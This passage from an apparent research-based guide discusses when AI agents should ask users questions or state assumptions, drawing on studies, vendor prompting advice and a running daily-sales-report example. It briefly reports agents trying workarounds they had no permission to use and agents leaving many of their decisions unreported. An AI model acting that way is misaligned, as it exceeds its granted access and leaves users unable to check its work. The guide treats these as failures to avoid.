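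In 98.6 percent of the runs that could succeed only with outside help, agents collected enough evidence, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs used up all 80 steps. Some agents also tried workarounds they had no permission to use.

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with an extra tool that ended the work and sent a report to a human, and with instructions on when to use it. Agents found the evidence just as quickly as before, but the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, and the average number of calls after finding it fell to 17.5. Agents could already end a run and report that they hadn't been able to verify their work, so the tool and its instructions seem to have worked much as the twenty-forty rule does for new employees, by making it clear that asking for help is acceptable.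 The study introduced both together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

The effect varied a lot between models. Kimi K2.5 had used up its steps in most of the runs that needed help, and the share of runs in which it did so fell by 73 percentage points. The two GPT-5.6 models had never used up their steps, but they now stopped after two to four further calls instead of ten or eleven. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 19.7 percent of the runs that needed it. For this model, the researchers added a program that watched for the telltale errors and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a new set of tasks, the reminder raised the rate of requests for help from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. A script removed the obstacle whenever the agent asked, and the share of completed repairs rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

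The tool also caused a few agents to give up too early. In ten runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help with a fault that would have disappeared after two failed calls. An agent therefore needs both a minimum and a maximum amount of effort before asking, as in the 15-minute rule. For a fault that may be temporary, the minimum is to try again.

These obstacles at least produced error messages. An agent that doesn't know which time zone the user wants gets no error, so it may be even less likely to notice that it should stop. Tao and colleagues, who studied web searches with missing details, reminded agents that a request might be ambiguous and that they could ask about it. Across ten models, the reminder raised the average share of correct final answers only from 28.6 to 33.7 percent.

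### When an answer still helps

An answer can also come too late to be much use. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at different points in the work. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment measured the effect of timing separately from their ability to notice that something was missing. It covered 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs.

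The missing information was sometimes the goal, such as what to produce, and sometimes an input, such as which data to use. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. The tool tasks took 6 to 20 actions, and the programming tasks took up to 121.

| When the agent got the information | Goal, tool tasks | Input, tool tasks | Goal, programming | Input, programming |
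|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10 percent of the work, while an answer about an input helps until about halfway. The results for the tool tasks fit this reasonably well, although learning the goal at 30 percent still gave the agent a quarter of the possible benefit. The results for the programming tasks don't fit, because an agent that learned the goal 70 percent of the way through still did much better than one that never learned it. The office tasks were so difficult that timing made little difference. Each column rests on only 18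 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

The 10 percent figure is also easy to misread. In a task of 6 to 20 actions, 10 percent is the first or second action, so taken literally, an agent that opened two files before asking would already be late. The right time to ask probably depends on how much the agent has built on a guess. Gulati and colleagues express this as a limit on the value of information, meaning how much an answer is expected to improve the result. If half of the agent's actions so far depended on the missing information, at most half of the answer's original value is left. By this reasoning, an answer loses no value while the agent reads files, but loses it quickly once the agent starts writing a report around the wrong goal.

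This also explains why delay is less harmful in the model by Wang and colleagues. Their agents work only on parts of the task that don't depend on the missing answer, so a late answer never invalidates work they have already done. The agents that Gulati and colleagues tested carried on with the whole task.

When agents decided for themselves when to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions (3 percent versus 11 percent), though the two models differ in many other ways.

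An agent can therefore search for a while without losing much, provided that it only reads. It should ask about the goal before it starts to build, but it can ask about an input a little later. For the daily report, it can keep the time zone in a single setting that the rest of the program reads. Then, if the user replies when the report is nearly finished, the agent only has to change one line and rerun its tests.

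## Choosing between a question and a stated assumption

Suppose an agent preparing a daily sales report has stopped searching and still doesn't know which time zone defines a business day, what to call the file, how wide to make the columns, or whether to list the shops by name or by sales. Asking about all four would annoy the user, but a wrong guess about the time zone could make the figures wrong. The agent has to decide which of these to ask about and which to settle with an assumption that it reports to the user.

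### What an answer is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement from learning an answer before acting. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied, the answer is worth nothing. Otherwise, its value is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong multiplied by the loss a wrong guess would cause, and the agent should ask when that value exceeds the burden of asking.

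Suppose an agent is 80 percent confident in its guess, a wrong guess would take 30 minutes to fix, and a question would take 2 minutes of the user's time. One guess in five is wrong, so guessing leads to an average of 6 minutes of fixing, and the agent should ask. If a wrong guess would take only 5 minutes to fix, the average falls to 1 minute, and the agent should make the assumption and tell the user.

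The two choices cost the same at a break-even confidence. If p is the agent's confidence, R the cost of fixing a wrong guess and Q the cost of the question, then

(1 − p) × R = Q, so p = 1 − Q/R

Below this confidence the agent should ask, and above it the agent should assume.

| Time to fix a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing at 80% confidence | Better choice | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
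| 5 minutes | 1 minute | Assume | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | Either | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes | Ask | 93.3% |
| 10 hours | 2 hours | Ask | 99.7% |

The time a user loses to a question includes the interruption. If the user is giving a presentation and loses the equivalent of 15 minutes instead of two, the break-even confidence for a 30-minute mistake falls from 93 to 50 percent. The calculation also assumes that the user knows the answer. If there is only a one-in-four chance of that, asking saves an average of 1.5 minutes instead of 6, which is less than the two minutes the question normally takes.

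Software designers used this reasoning long before language models. Horvitz's 1999 Microsoft Research paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming e-mail and estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and filled in the appointment if it was high.

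To compare acting with doing nothing, Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants the service or doesn't. If B is the benefit of acting when the user wants the service and H is the harm of acting when they don't, the two choices have equal expected value when the probability that the user wants the service is H/(H + B). If an unwanted appointment window does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 75 percent sure that the user wants the window.

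LookOut could also do less when it couldn't identify the day of a meeting. It opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. The agent could similarly list late New York sales on a separate line of the daily report. The accounts department could then add them to either day, although it might not want that chore every morning.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo or to notice

An agent can't fix every mistake by redoing its work. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that nobody needs last year's export files, and replacing them would take ten hours. Deleting them would lose 6 minutes on average, so the agent should still ask. If it instead moves the files to a folder from which the user can restore them, a mistake takes very little time to fix. But if the agent isn't allowed to delete files, correctly predicting that the user would agree doesn't make the deletion acceptable.

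Other mistakes are easy to fix but hard to notice, such as the wrong time zone in the daily report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent is 80 percent confident in its choice of time zone, and that a wrong one takes 5 minutes to fix if the user notices it but 120 minutes if the accounts department uses the figures first.

| What the agent does | Chance that the user notices a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing |
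|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 75% | 6.75 minutes |
| Mentions the assumption deep in a long message | 90% | 3.3 minutes |
| States the assumption where the user will read it | 98% | 1.46 minutes |

Only the last of these takes less time than a 2-minute question. A stated assumption can therefore replace a question only if the user is likely to read it before relying on the work.

### How OpenAI's advice changed

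OpenAI's advice on prompting its models has become more specific about when they should ask questions. *GPT-5 for Coding*, a 2025 tip sheet, includes a sample instruction not to ask the human to confirm assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". Under this instruction, the agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it after finishing. OpenAI offered this as one way to control an agent's eagerness, and also recommended specifying when the agent should check in with the user.

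Working from a stated assumption suits a user who leaves an agent running overnight and would rather find a draft in the morning than a question. People often find it easier to correct a draft than to describe what they want in advance. But the user can't correct an e-mail the agent has already sent. And if the agent makes an assumption early and reports it only at the end, everything it built in between may need to change.

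The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* instructs the agent not to end on clarifications "unless truly blocked", and to finish each run with either an edit or an explicit blocker and a targeted question. This stops an agent from handing back half-finished work over a trivial choice. But like the planning instructions that OpenAI replaced in January 2026, it discourages questions about preferences, because an agent that can pick an option isn't blocked. Under this instruction, an agent that is 50 percent sure should guess even when a mistake would take an hour to fix, so it would spend an average of 30 minutes per guess fixing mistakes.

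OpenAI says it tuned this prompt on internal tests for several qualities, including "bias for action", and acknowledges that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". Automated tests often have nobody to answer questions, so an agent that stops to ask may fail. A prompt that does well on such tests may therefore lead an agent to ask too few questions when a user is present.

Later guides paid more attention to consequences. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the agent proceeds when it knows what the user wants and its next step is low-risk and reversible. It asks before steps that are irreversible or have outside effects, such as purchases, and when it lacks sensitive information or a choice that "would materially change the outcome". If it must proceed without something it needs, it should label its assumptions and choose a reversible action. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also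 lists "meaningful risk" as a reason to ask. It recommends decision rules for such judgments and reserves words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for requirements with no exceptions.

OpenAI lists the reasons for GPT-6.2 to stop and check with the user, such as a significant change in scope or an irreversible action. Otherwise the agent should make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. This is partly meant to reduce unnecessary questions, since OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear.

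The later advice fits the value of information best, because an agent can often check whether a step is reversible. But the agent can still make mistakes. The time zone in the daily report is a one-line setting, so an agent could easily class it as a reversible assumption, even though the accounts department may not be able to undo what it has done with the figures. The list for GPT-6.2 also includes decisions that the user needs to resolve, but an agent won't stop if it doesn't recognize the time zone as one of them.

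Asking also causes less delay when the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, which the method in OpenAI's *Async tool calling* allows. If the user dismisses the question or takes too long, the application can report that there is no answer, and the agent can then make an assumption and state it.

### Testing whether an answer would change the program

A programming agent can test whether an answer matters by writing the program both ways. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, built a system that does this before it asks anything. Published in October, it works in four steps:

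1. A model lists possible questions about the request over several rounds and merges those that overlap. It stops when two rounds in a row add nothing new, or when it reaches a set limit.
2. It writes two plausible answers to each question. It drops questions that don't concern what the program must do, and those that the request already answers. To drop a question as answered, it has to cite the text that settles it.
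3. For each answer, it writes three programs and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. If at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on an output, that output counts as stable. The question survives if the two answers lead to different stable outputs for at least one input.
4. It asks the surviving questions one at a time. After each reply, it considers whether the others still need asking, and it stops after five at most.

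For the daily report, one answer would be London time and the other each shop's local time. The two sets of programs would put an 11:30 p.m. sale in New York on different dates, so the question would be kept. Requiring two programs to agree reduces the risk of mistaking a bug in one of them for a real difference.

Fang and colleagues tested the system on 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete task came with a list of the questions an agent needed to ask. The table gives averages for four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. F1 combines the first two columns and is high only when both are high.

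| Method | Questions asked that were needed | Needed questions that it asked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Ask when programs written from the same request disagree | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA was clearly the best of these, but it still missed most of the needed questions, and more than half of the questions it asked were not needed. Models on their own erred mainly by failing to ask needed questions. GPT-5.5 asked only 15 percent of them, although 59 percent of the questions it asked were needed.

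Fang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5-mini. Removing the program test lowered the share of questions that were needed from 36 to 28 percent, and removing the check for questions that the request already answered lowered it to 26 percent. Rereading the request thus prevented more needless questions than running six programs did, and it takes much less computation.

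Better questions made little difference to the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6 percent passed the tests under CONTRA, compared with 62.5 percent when the model decided for itself. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3 and 56.1 percent. Fang and colleagues point out that a program can fail even when the agent has learned the right requirements. Another likely reason is that the models often guessed correctly without asking. CONTRA checks whether two answers lead to different results, but it doesn't estimate how likely a wrong guess is or how much harm it would do, so a question about the format of a number could pass the check as easily as one about which sales to count.

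### Assumptions the agent doesn't notice

An agent can follow advice to document its assumptions only if it detects them. Fang and colleagues also built an add-on for Claude Code that checks for assumptions after the agent finishes its work. One model extracts decisions from the agent's final message, while another examines the request and the changed code without access to that message.

In one demonstration, an agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent reported that Brotli was included when available. But Brotli support needed version 1.25 or later of another library, and Requests still accepted version 1.21.1. Someone with version 1.24 would read in the documentation that Brotli worked and then not get it. The request hadn't specified whether to require the newer version, show a warning or leave the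 mismatch in place, and the agent didn't mention the choice in its report.

On 40 small tasks from real Python projects, the add-on listed 262 decisions. The agent had not reported 116 of them (44 percent), which were found only by the model that examined the code. The decisions Claude Code did report were also hard to check. Only 2.9 percent of its entries covered what the request left open, what the agent chose and what it could have chosen instead, compared with 46.3 percent with the add-on. A Claude model judged the reports, and the study didn't test whether they helped users catch mistakes.

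The add-on found between six and seven decisions per task, even though each task changed a single function. That is far too many to ask about, and probably too many to read after every small change. The add-on prioritizes them by factors such as how much they affect and how easily someone could reverse them. In the Brotli demonstration, the coding took 40 seconds and cost 47 cents, and the review added 90 seconds and 17 cents before the user saw the report.

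### Simulating the user's reply

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an agent that estimates the value of an answer directly. REVOIR lists several things the user might want and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation so far. For each one, it simulates the user's reply to a question, works out its own next action, and scores the result. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the question and reply.

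In simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. An agent that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent while asking roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about 6 percentage points, but only when it had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it roughly matched that agent while asking one eleventh as many questions.

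In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct wrong answers. With corrections allowed, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. This supports OpenAI's 2025 advice for cases where a correction really is easy to make. A chatbot user sees a wrong answer at once, but the user of the daily report might not notice a wrong time zone for weeks.

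More reasoning didn't lead ordinary agents to ask more questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few once Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set its reasoning effort above low. They suggest that it spent the extra effort improving its answer instead of considering whether to ask.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and its tests used simulated users. It also depends on its list of possibilities. If the list omits the possibility that each shop might use its own local time, the question will seem to have little value.

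### How far to trust the agent's confidence

To choose between asking a question and stating an assumption, an agent needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Agents often give a single confidence score, which doesn't distinguish a hard task from a vague request. An agent might be unsure which shirt to buy because the shop sells many similar ones, or because the user didn't mention a size. Asking the user helps only in the second case.

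In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (June 2026) had models give one score for their confidence in the next action and another for how incomplete the request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). The agent had to ask a question if the incompleteness score was 0.5 or higher. On simulated household tasks, half of them with a detail removed, the average F1 for spotting incomplete requests rose from 0.39 with a single score to 0.68 with two.

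The right cutoff varied a lot between models. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75, DeepSeek's F1 on the household tasks improved from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07 because it almost stopped asking. The type of task mattered too, since at the standard cutoff GPT-5.1 asked a question for about 48 percent of the incomplete household requests but only about 11 percent of the incomplete shopping requests.

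Every model was also overconfident about its actions. GPT-5.1's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the method and the type of task. Matsnev concludes that such scores can help rank cases by certainty but should not be read as probabilities until they have been corrected against actual results. The extra scoring may also distract the agent from its task. Average success fell from 28.6 percent with one score to 27.0 percent with two, though this difference could be chance because each combination covered only about 100 tasks.

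These scores measured confidence that an action would succeed, so the error may be different for guesses about what a user wants. Even a moderate error matters when mistakes take a long time to fix. Suppose an agent claims 95 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time. If a mistake takes 30 minutes to fix, the agent will calculate that guessing loses 1.5 minutes on average and go ahead, when the true average is 9 minutes and it should have asked. If a mistake takes 5 minutes to fix, the true average is 1.5 minutes, and guessing is still the right choice. An agent can usually estimate how much work a mistake would cause better than it can estimate its own confidence, for example by counting the files that depend on an assumption. When a mistake would cause a lot of work and only the user can know the answer, the agent should ask even if its confidence is high.

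## Writing the question and keeping the answer

The agent preparing the daily sales report has decided to ask the user which day a late sale in New York belongs to. The user hasn't read any of the files the agent searched and may see the question on a phone between meetings. The agent should write a question the user can answer in a few seconds, then save the answer where the next agent will find it.

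### Six parts of a good question

To ask a good question, an agent should state the decision the user needs to make, what it found, and why that doesn't settle the matter. It should then offer two to four distinct options, recommend one, and say what it will do if nobody replies. Some of this comes from forum advice and some from the instructions companies give their agents. When OpenAI added a question tool to Codex in January 2026, Rao specified its format in detail in *Feat: request user input tool*.

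| Part | Raymond and Moen on forum questions | Instructions for agents |
|---|---|---|
| The decision needed | Be explicit about what helpers should do | Rao: use a single sentence |
| What the agent found | Describe your research | OpenAI: present concrete candidates, such as file paths |
| Why that doesn't settle it | If you mention a guess, explain why it isn't working | OpenAI: ask about a fact only if the search left several candidates or a gap |
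| Two to four options | No equivalent | OpenAI: make the options mutually exclusive |
| A recommended default | Label a guess as a guess | Rao: put the recommended option first, and give each option one sentence on its effect |
| What happens without a reply | No equivalent | OpenAI: proceed with the recommended option and record it as an assumption |

Raymond and Moen discourage guesses because forum experts diagnose problems better than the people asking do, and these experts want to see the raw symptoms. An agent often knows the code better than its user does, so its recommendation is more useful than a newcomer's guess.

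Anthropic tried three ways of asking before it settled on a separate tool. Questions in plain text seemed to take users too long to answer. Attaching questions to Claude's finished plan confused Claude, and a user's answers could contradict the plan. Anthropic next had Claude write questions in a fixed text format, but Claude sometimes dropped options or added extra sentences. The separate tool shows the options in a window and pauses the work. OpenAI also eventually forbade Codex to mix questions with plan content. Neither company published measurements of how well its format works.

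The right answer may not be among the options an agent offers, so Anthropic recommends including an "Other" choice with room to type. LangChain tells its agent to offer options only when there are clear ones. For example, if the agent needs to know the largest file the accounts department's software accepts, it would have to invent any options.

A recommendation can also discourage thought. Claude Code's users accept nearly all permission requests, and some people will probably accept a recommended option just as automatically. The agent should give a reason for its recommendation so that the user has something to disagree with.

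### Three versions of the business-day question

A bad version is "What time zone should I use?" The user can't tell what the choice affects and may answer "London" because that is where they work.

A better version is "Should the daily report use UTC, London time or each shop's local time? The monthly report uses UTC and the weekly one uses London time." This shows some research and offers options, but the user still has to work out how each option would change the figures.

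A good version asks about the sales themselves:

> Should a sale at 11:30 p.m. in New York count toward that day or, going by London time, the next day? The weekly report uses London days, but that choice dates from before the New York shop opened, and the New York manager has since complained that evening sales appear on the wrong day. I found no decision in the project or in the messages I can read. Option 1, which I recommend, is to use each shop's own day. This fixes the New York manager's problem, but the daily totals won't add up to the weekly ones. Option 2 is to use London days for every shop. The totals will match the weekly report, but about 6 percent of last month's sales would move to another date. I'm building the rest of the report now. If you haven't replied when it's ready, I'll draft it using each shop's own day, and I won't send it to anyone until you confirm.

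The agent left out UTC because it is never more than an hour from London time and nobody seems to have chosen it deliberately. The agent also checked that both options are possible. New York's day usually ends at 5 a.m. in London, four hours before the report is due.

### When nobody replies

OpenAI's rule of proceeding with the recommended option is fairly safe in Plan mode, because the user can read the recorded assumption before anyone builds anything. It is riskier when the agent is already doing the work, especially if the user has little time to reply.

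*Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) reports that Codex can attach a time limit to a question and that some users have seen it choose an answer after 60 seconds of silence. Mercer, a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents, suggests letting Codex use default answers for harmless choices in read-only research but requiring it to wait for a reply before it deletes anything, spends money or contacts anyone. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a September test version in which questions wait in a list while Codex works, and the countdown on a new question disappears when the user opens it.

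A time limit can also give the agent false information. In June 2026 a user of the code editor Cursor reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that questions expired while they were still typing, erasing the answer. The agent then received a message that the user had skipped the questions and it should continue with what it had. Cursor's support staff replied that recent versions no longer had the time limit. The user tried three more times on a version that should have included the change, and the questions expired each time.

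That agent would reasonably conclude that the user didn't care, even though the user was halfway through an answer. Software should therefore report "no answer yet" separately from "the user skipped this", and an agent shouldn't describe a default as the user's choice.

### The XY problem

Programmers call one common mistake in asking for help the "XY problem". Someone wants to do X, decides that Y is the way to do it, gets stuck, and asks only about Y. Raymond and Moen don't use the name, but they give an example. A newcomer asks how to make a drawing program's color picker accept a certain kind of number, but the newcomer's goal is to replace an image's table of colors, and another tool might do that better. They advise describing the goal first and then the step that is causing trouble.

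Agents can make the same mistake after working on one approach for a while. Suppose the agent decides to store a business date with every sale and finds that it can't change the database. It asks, "May I have permission to add a column to the sales table?" The user sees a request for access and either grants it or refuses. If the agent had written, "I need to group sales by business day, and the only way I've found is to add a column," the user or a colleague might have pointed out that the report could work out the date each time it runs, without any change to the database.

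Multiple-choice questions can hide the mistake. "Should I put the business date in a new column or a new table?" offers two options, but both involve changing the database, which may not be necessary. Before asking, the agent should check whether its options are different ways to reach the user's goal or only different ways to carry out its own plan.

The user's request can have the same fault. Someone might ask the agent to convert every timestamp in the database to London time when they only want one report to match the bank statements. The agent should ask about the purpose here, because the conversion would affect every other report. It shouldn't ask for the purpose of a minor request, such as widening a column.

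### How much to show and how many questions to ask

Raymond and Moen warn that "volume is not precision" and recommend stating the problem at the top if the account is longer than about four paragraphs. Four paragraphs is already long for an agent's question. A finding belongs in the question if it could change the user's choice or help the user notice a bad search. For example, "I found no decision in the messages I can read" is worth including because the user may reply that the decision is in meeting minutes. The names of the twelve files the agent read can go in a log that the user opens only if something looks wrong.

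Codex reports much of its searching before it asks anything. In Plan mode, OpenAI requires Codex to give frequent updates of one or two sentences on what it has discovered and why it is changing direction. A user who has read these updates needs less explanation in the question, but the question should still make sense to one who has been away.

Grouping questions reduces interruptions. LangChain tells its agent to put related questions in one call, and Anthropic's tool accepts up to four. Rao preferred one question unless several independent decisions were blocking progress, and allowed at most three. OpenAI later added an instruction to send four to ten at a time, which exceeded the original limit of three, but its staff soon removed the instruction.

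An agent can usually group its questions unless one answer could make another question unnecessary. It can ask about the business day and the file format together, because neither answer affects the other. It should wait to ask whether to explain the mismatch with the weekly totals, since there will be no mismatch if the user chooses London days. It also shouldn't delay an urgent question to collect minor ones.

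### Which missing information matters

A well-written question can still ask for something useless, or something the user doesn't know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both cases in *Asking What Matters*, using reports of real software problems. They read experts' comments on 112 vague reports and sorted the missing information into six categories. They then had GPT-5 rewrite 500 complete reports with one to three of these categories removed. An agent that couldn't ask questions solved 23.7 percent of the 700 rewritten versions it attempted, compared with 43.8 percent when it had the full reports.

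The researchers calculated Shapley values to estimate how much each category mattered. These values divide the credit for a prediction among several factors, according to how much the prediction changes when each factor joins the others. The table shows the resulting weights and how often two models asked about each category. CLARITI is a small model that they trained to ask questions.

| Missing information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
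|---|---|---|---|
| What error occurs | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to build the solution | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the problem | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside documents | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also conclude that people don't necessarily omit the information that matters most, but their figures conflict. Their table lists error information as missing from 65 percent of the vague reports and expected behavior from 33 percent, while their text swaps the two percentages.

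The ranking applies to repairs, where an error message often leads straight to the faulty code. But the agent's question about the daily sales report is entirely about what should happen. The models in the study also wrote their questions from the bug report alone, without opening the project. An agent that can run the program may see the error message itself, so some of the study's most valuable questions would be over-asking for an agent that searches first.

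To study which questions users could answer, the researchers compared questions whose answers were in the full report with questions whose answers weren't. The answerable ones tended to do four things:

- They requested something the user could share, such as an error log, instead of asking about the program's internal order of operations.
- They asked for a precise value. "Which Python version?" is easier to answer than "What is the optimal version?"
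- They asked for a small amount, such as a ten-line example instead of a description of the whole system.
- They asked for something the user could do or observe, such as running a test, instead of what would happen if somebody rewrote the code.

The differences were fairly small, and a real user may know more or less than the report contains.

The researchers trained CLARITI to favor the categories with high weights and to avoid questions that the report already answered, that would fit any report, or that the user couldn't answer. They tested it on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

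| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Reports solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41 percent fewer questions, and recovered three quarters of the performance the agent lost because of the missing information. For a report of unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example and the software versions. One of GPT-5's questions was whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which few users would know. For another report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none.

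Even so, only about 37 percent of CLARITI's questions were answerable. When the researchers left out the training for answerability, the agent solved 24.4 percent of reports, barely more than it solved without any questions. They suggest that useless exchanges distract the agent. This may be part of the reason, but the share of answerable questions fell only to 34 percent, which seems too small a drop to explain the whole loss.

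### Asking while the user is still writing

An assistant can also ask before the user has finished the request. Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Prompting Assistant*, built one that reads a request as the user types it. A small program that needs little computing power follows every word and decides whether to wait, keep watching a possible problem, or call a larger model. If called, the larger model checks whether the problem is real and may ask one question, which the user can answer, dismiss or leave for later.

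In their example, a user describing an online shop lists the payment methods, and the assistant asks what should happen if a payment fails. Later the user allows purchases without an account but also wants every order to appear in the customer's account. If the assistant points out this conflict immediately, the user can choose between the two requirements before writing more that depend on that choice.

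Le and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 programming tasks with 353 blockers, using language models to simulate the people writing the requests. Whenever a model accepted a question, the researchers deleted everything after that point and had the model continue from the corrected text. This wouldn't be possible with a person who remembers what they wrote.

Without help, the three simulated writers tried to deal with 16–31 percent of the blockers, correctly or not. The share rose to 29–52 percent with questions during writing, 63–75 percent with questions after writing, and 76–80 percent with both. Questions during writing worked mainly as reminders, since they prompted writers to add missing information much more often than to fix an ambiguity or contradiction.

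The assistant asked about two thirds of the blockers it detected within about half a minute of the problem becoming clear, as estimated from typing speed. It took more than three and a half minutes to ask about the rest. The simulated writers accepted at least 93 percent of its questions, but real people may be less patient when a question interrupts them mid-sentence.

Asking early helps because the user is present and thinking about the task. But Le and colleagues' assistant has only the request, so it can't tell which gaps the project's files would fill. It would fit the search-first rule better if it searched the project while the user typed, or asked only about what the user wants.

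OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests a similar but simpler method, in which users who have only a rough idea ask Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions before it writes any code.

### Where to keep the answer

An answer that stays in the conversation is easy to lose. Codex automatically summarizes long conversations, and the summary may omit the answer. A colleague's agent may never see the conversation. Raymond and Moen ask forum users to post a short note on what solved their problem, with the dead ends after the solution. An agent can leave a similar note in one of four places.

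| Place | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | Rules that apply to most work on the project | It gets long, and agents read all of it every time |
| Agent memory, meaning notes that the software keeps between sessions | One user's habits, such as preferring short summaries | Colleagues and their agents usually can't see it |
| An issue, meaning an entry in the project's list of problems and tasks | An answer that affects one piece of work | People rarely look at it once the work is finished |
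| A decision record, meaning a short document about one choice and its reasons | A choice that somebody may question later | Agents have to know that it exists |

OpenAI recommends keeping the instruction file short and adding rules only after repeated mistakes. When Codex makes the same mistake twice, OpenAI suggests asking it to review what happened and update the file. If an agent waits for a repeat before saving a user's answer, somebody has to answer the same question twice. It would be better to put the first answer in a decision record immediately, and move it to the instruction file if it affects a lot of work.

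The instruction file can also include one line on where the decision records are and when to read them. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Code's documentation. Users rarely asked about it, so including all of it in the system prompt would have distracted Claude from programming. Anthropic instead gave Claude a link, and later a separate agent that searches the documentation and returns only the answer.

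Codex also reads instruction files at several levels. A personal file applies to all of a user's projects, a project file to one project, and a folder's file to the work in that folder. The most specific file takes priority. The business-day rule belongs with the sales reports, because in the user's personal file it could affect a project for another company.

### What to record, and how it goes out of date

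A useful record contains the answer, the date, the scope and the name of whoever decided. It should also give the reason and, if possible, what would reopen the question. For the sales report, it might read:

> The daily sales report counts each sale on the shop's local date. The head of accounts decided this on 12 May 2026 because the New York manager needs each evening's sales on the right day. This applies only to the daily report, and the weekly report stays on London time to match the bank statements. We should reconsider the decision if we open a shop whose day ends after 9 a.m. in London.

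A stored preference can go out of date even if nobody changes their mind. If the company opens a shop in Honolulu, that shop's day won't be over when the report is due. An agent that finds only "use local dates" will probably follow it and send incomplete figures. An agent with the full record can see that the rule no longer works even though the reason for it still holds, and can ask a much narrower question.

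An answer can also go out of date because someone changes their mind or a new person takes over the job. If a new head of accounts asks for London days, the agent should mark the old record as replaced and link it to the new one, so that a later search doesn't find two conflicting answers. A record's age alone isn't a reason to ask again if nothing the rule depends on has changed.

The record must also distinguish the user's decisions from the agent's defaults. Suppose nobody answered the business-day question and the agent used local days. If it records "the user chose local days", later agents will treat the guess as an instruction. It should mark the choice "assumed, not confirmed", and the next agent should raise the question when the user is available.

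### Whether stored answers help agents

Agents use what they find in instruction files. In the studies by Xu and Wu and by Mehtiyev and colleagues, they often did so even though the researchers had put errors in the file or left it out of date. These results show that stored answers influence agents and that bad ones do harm, but they don't show that good ones help.

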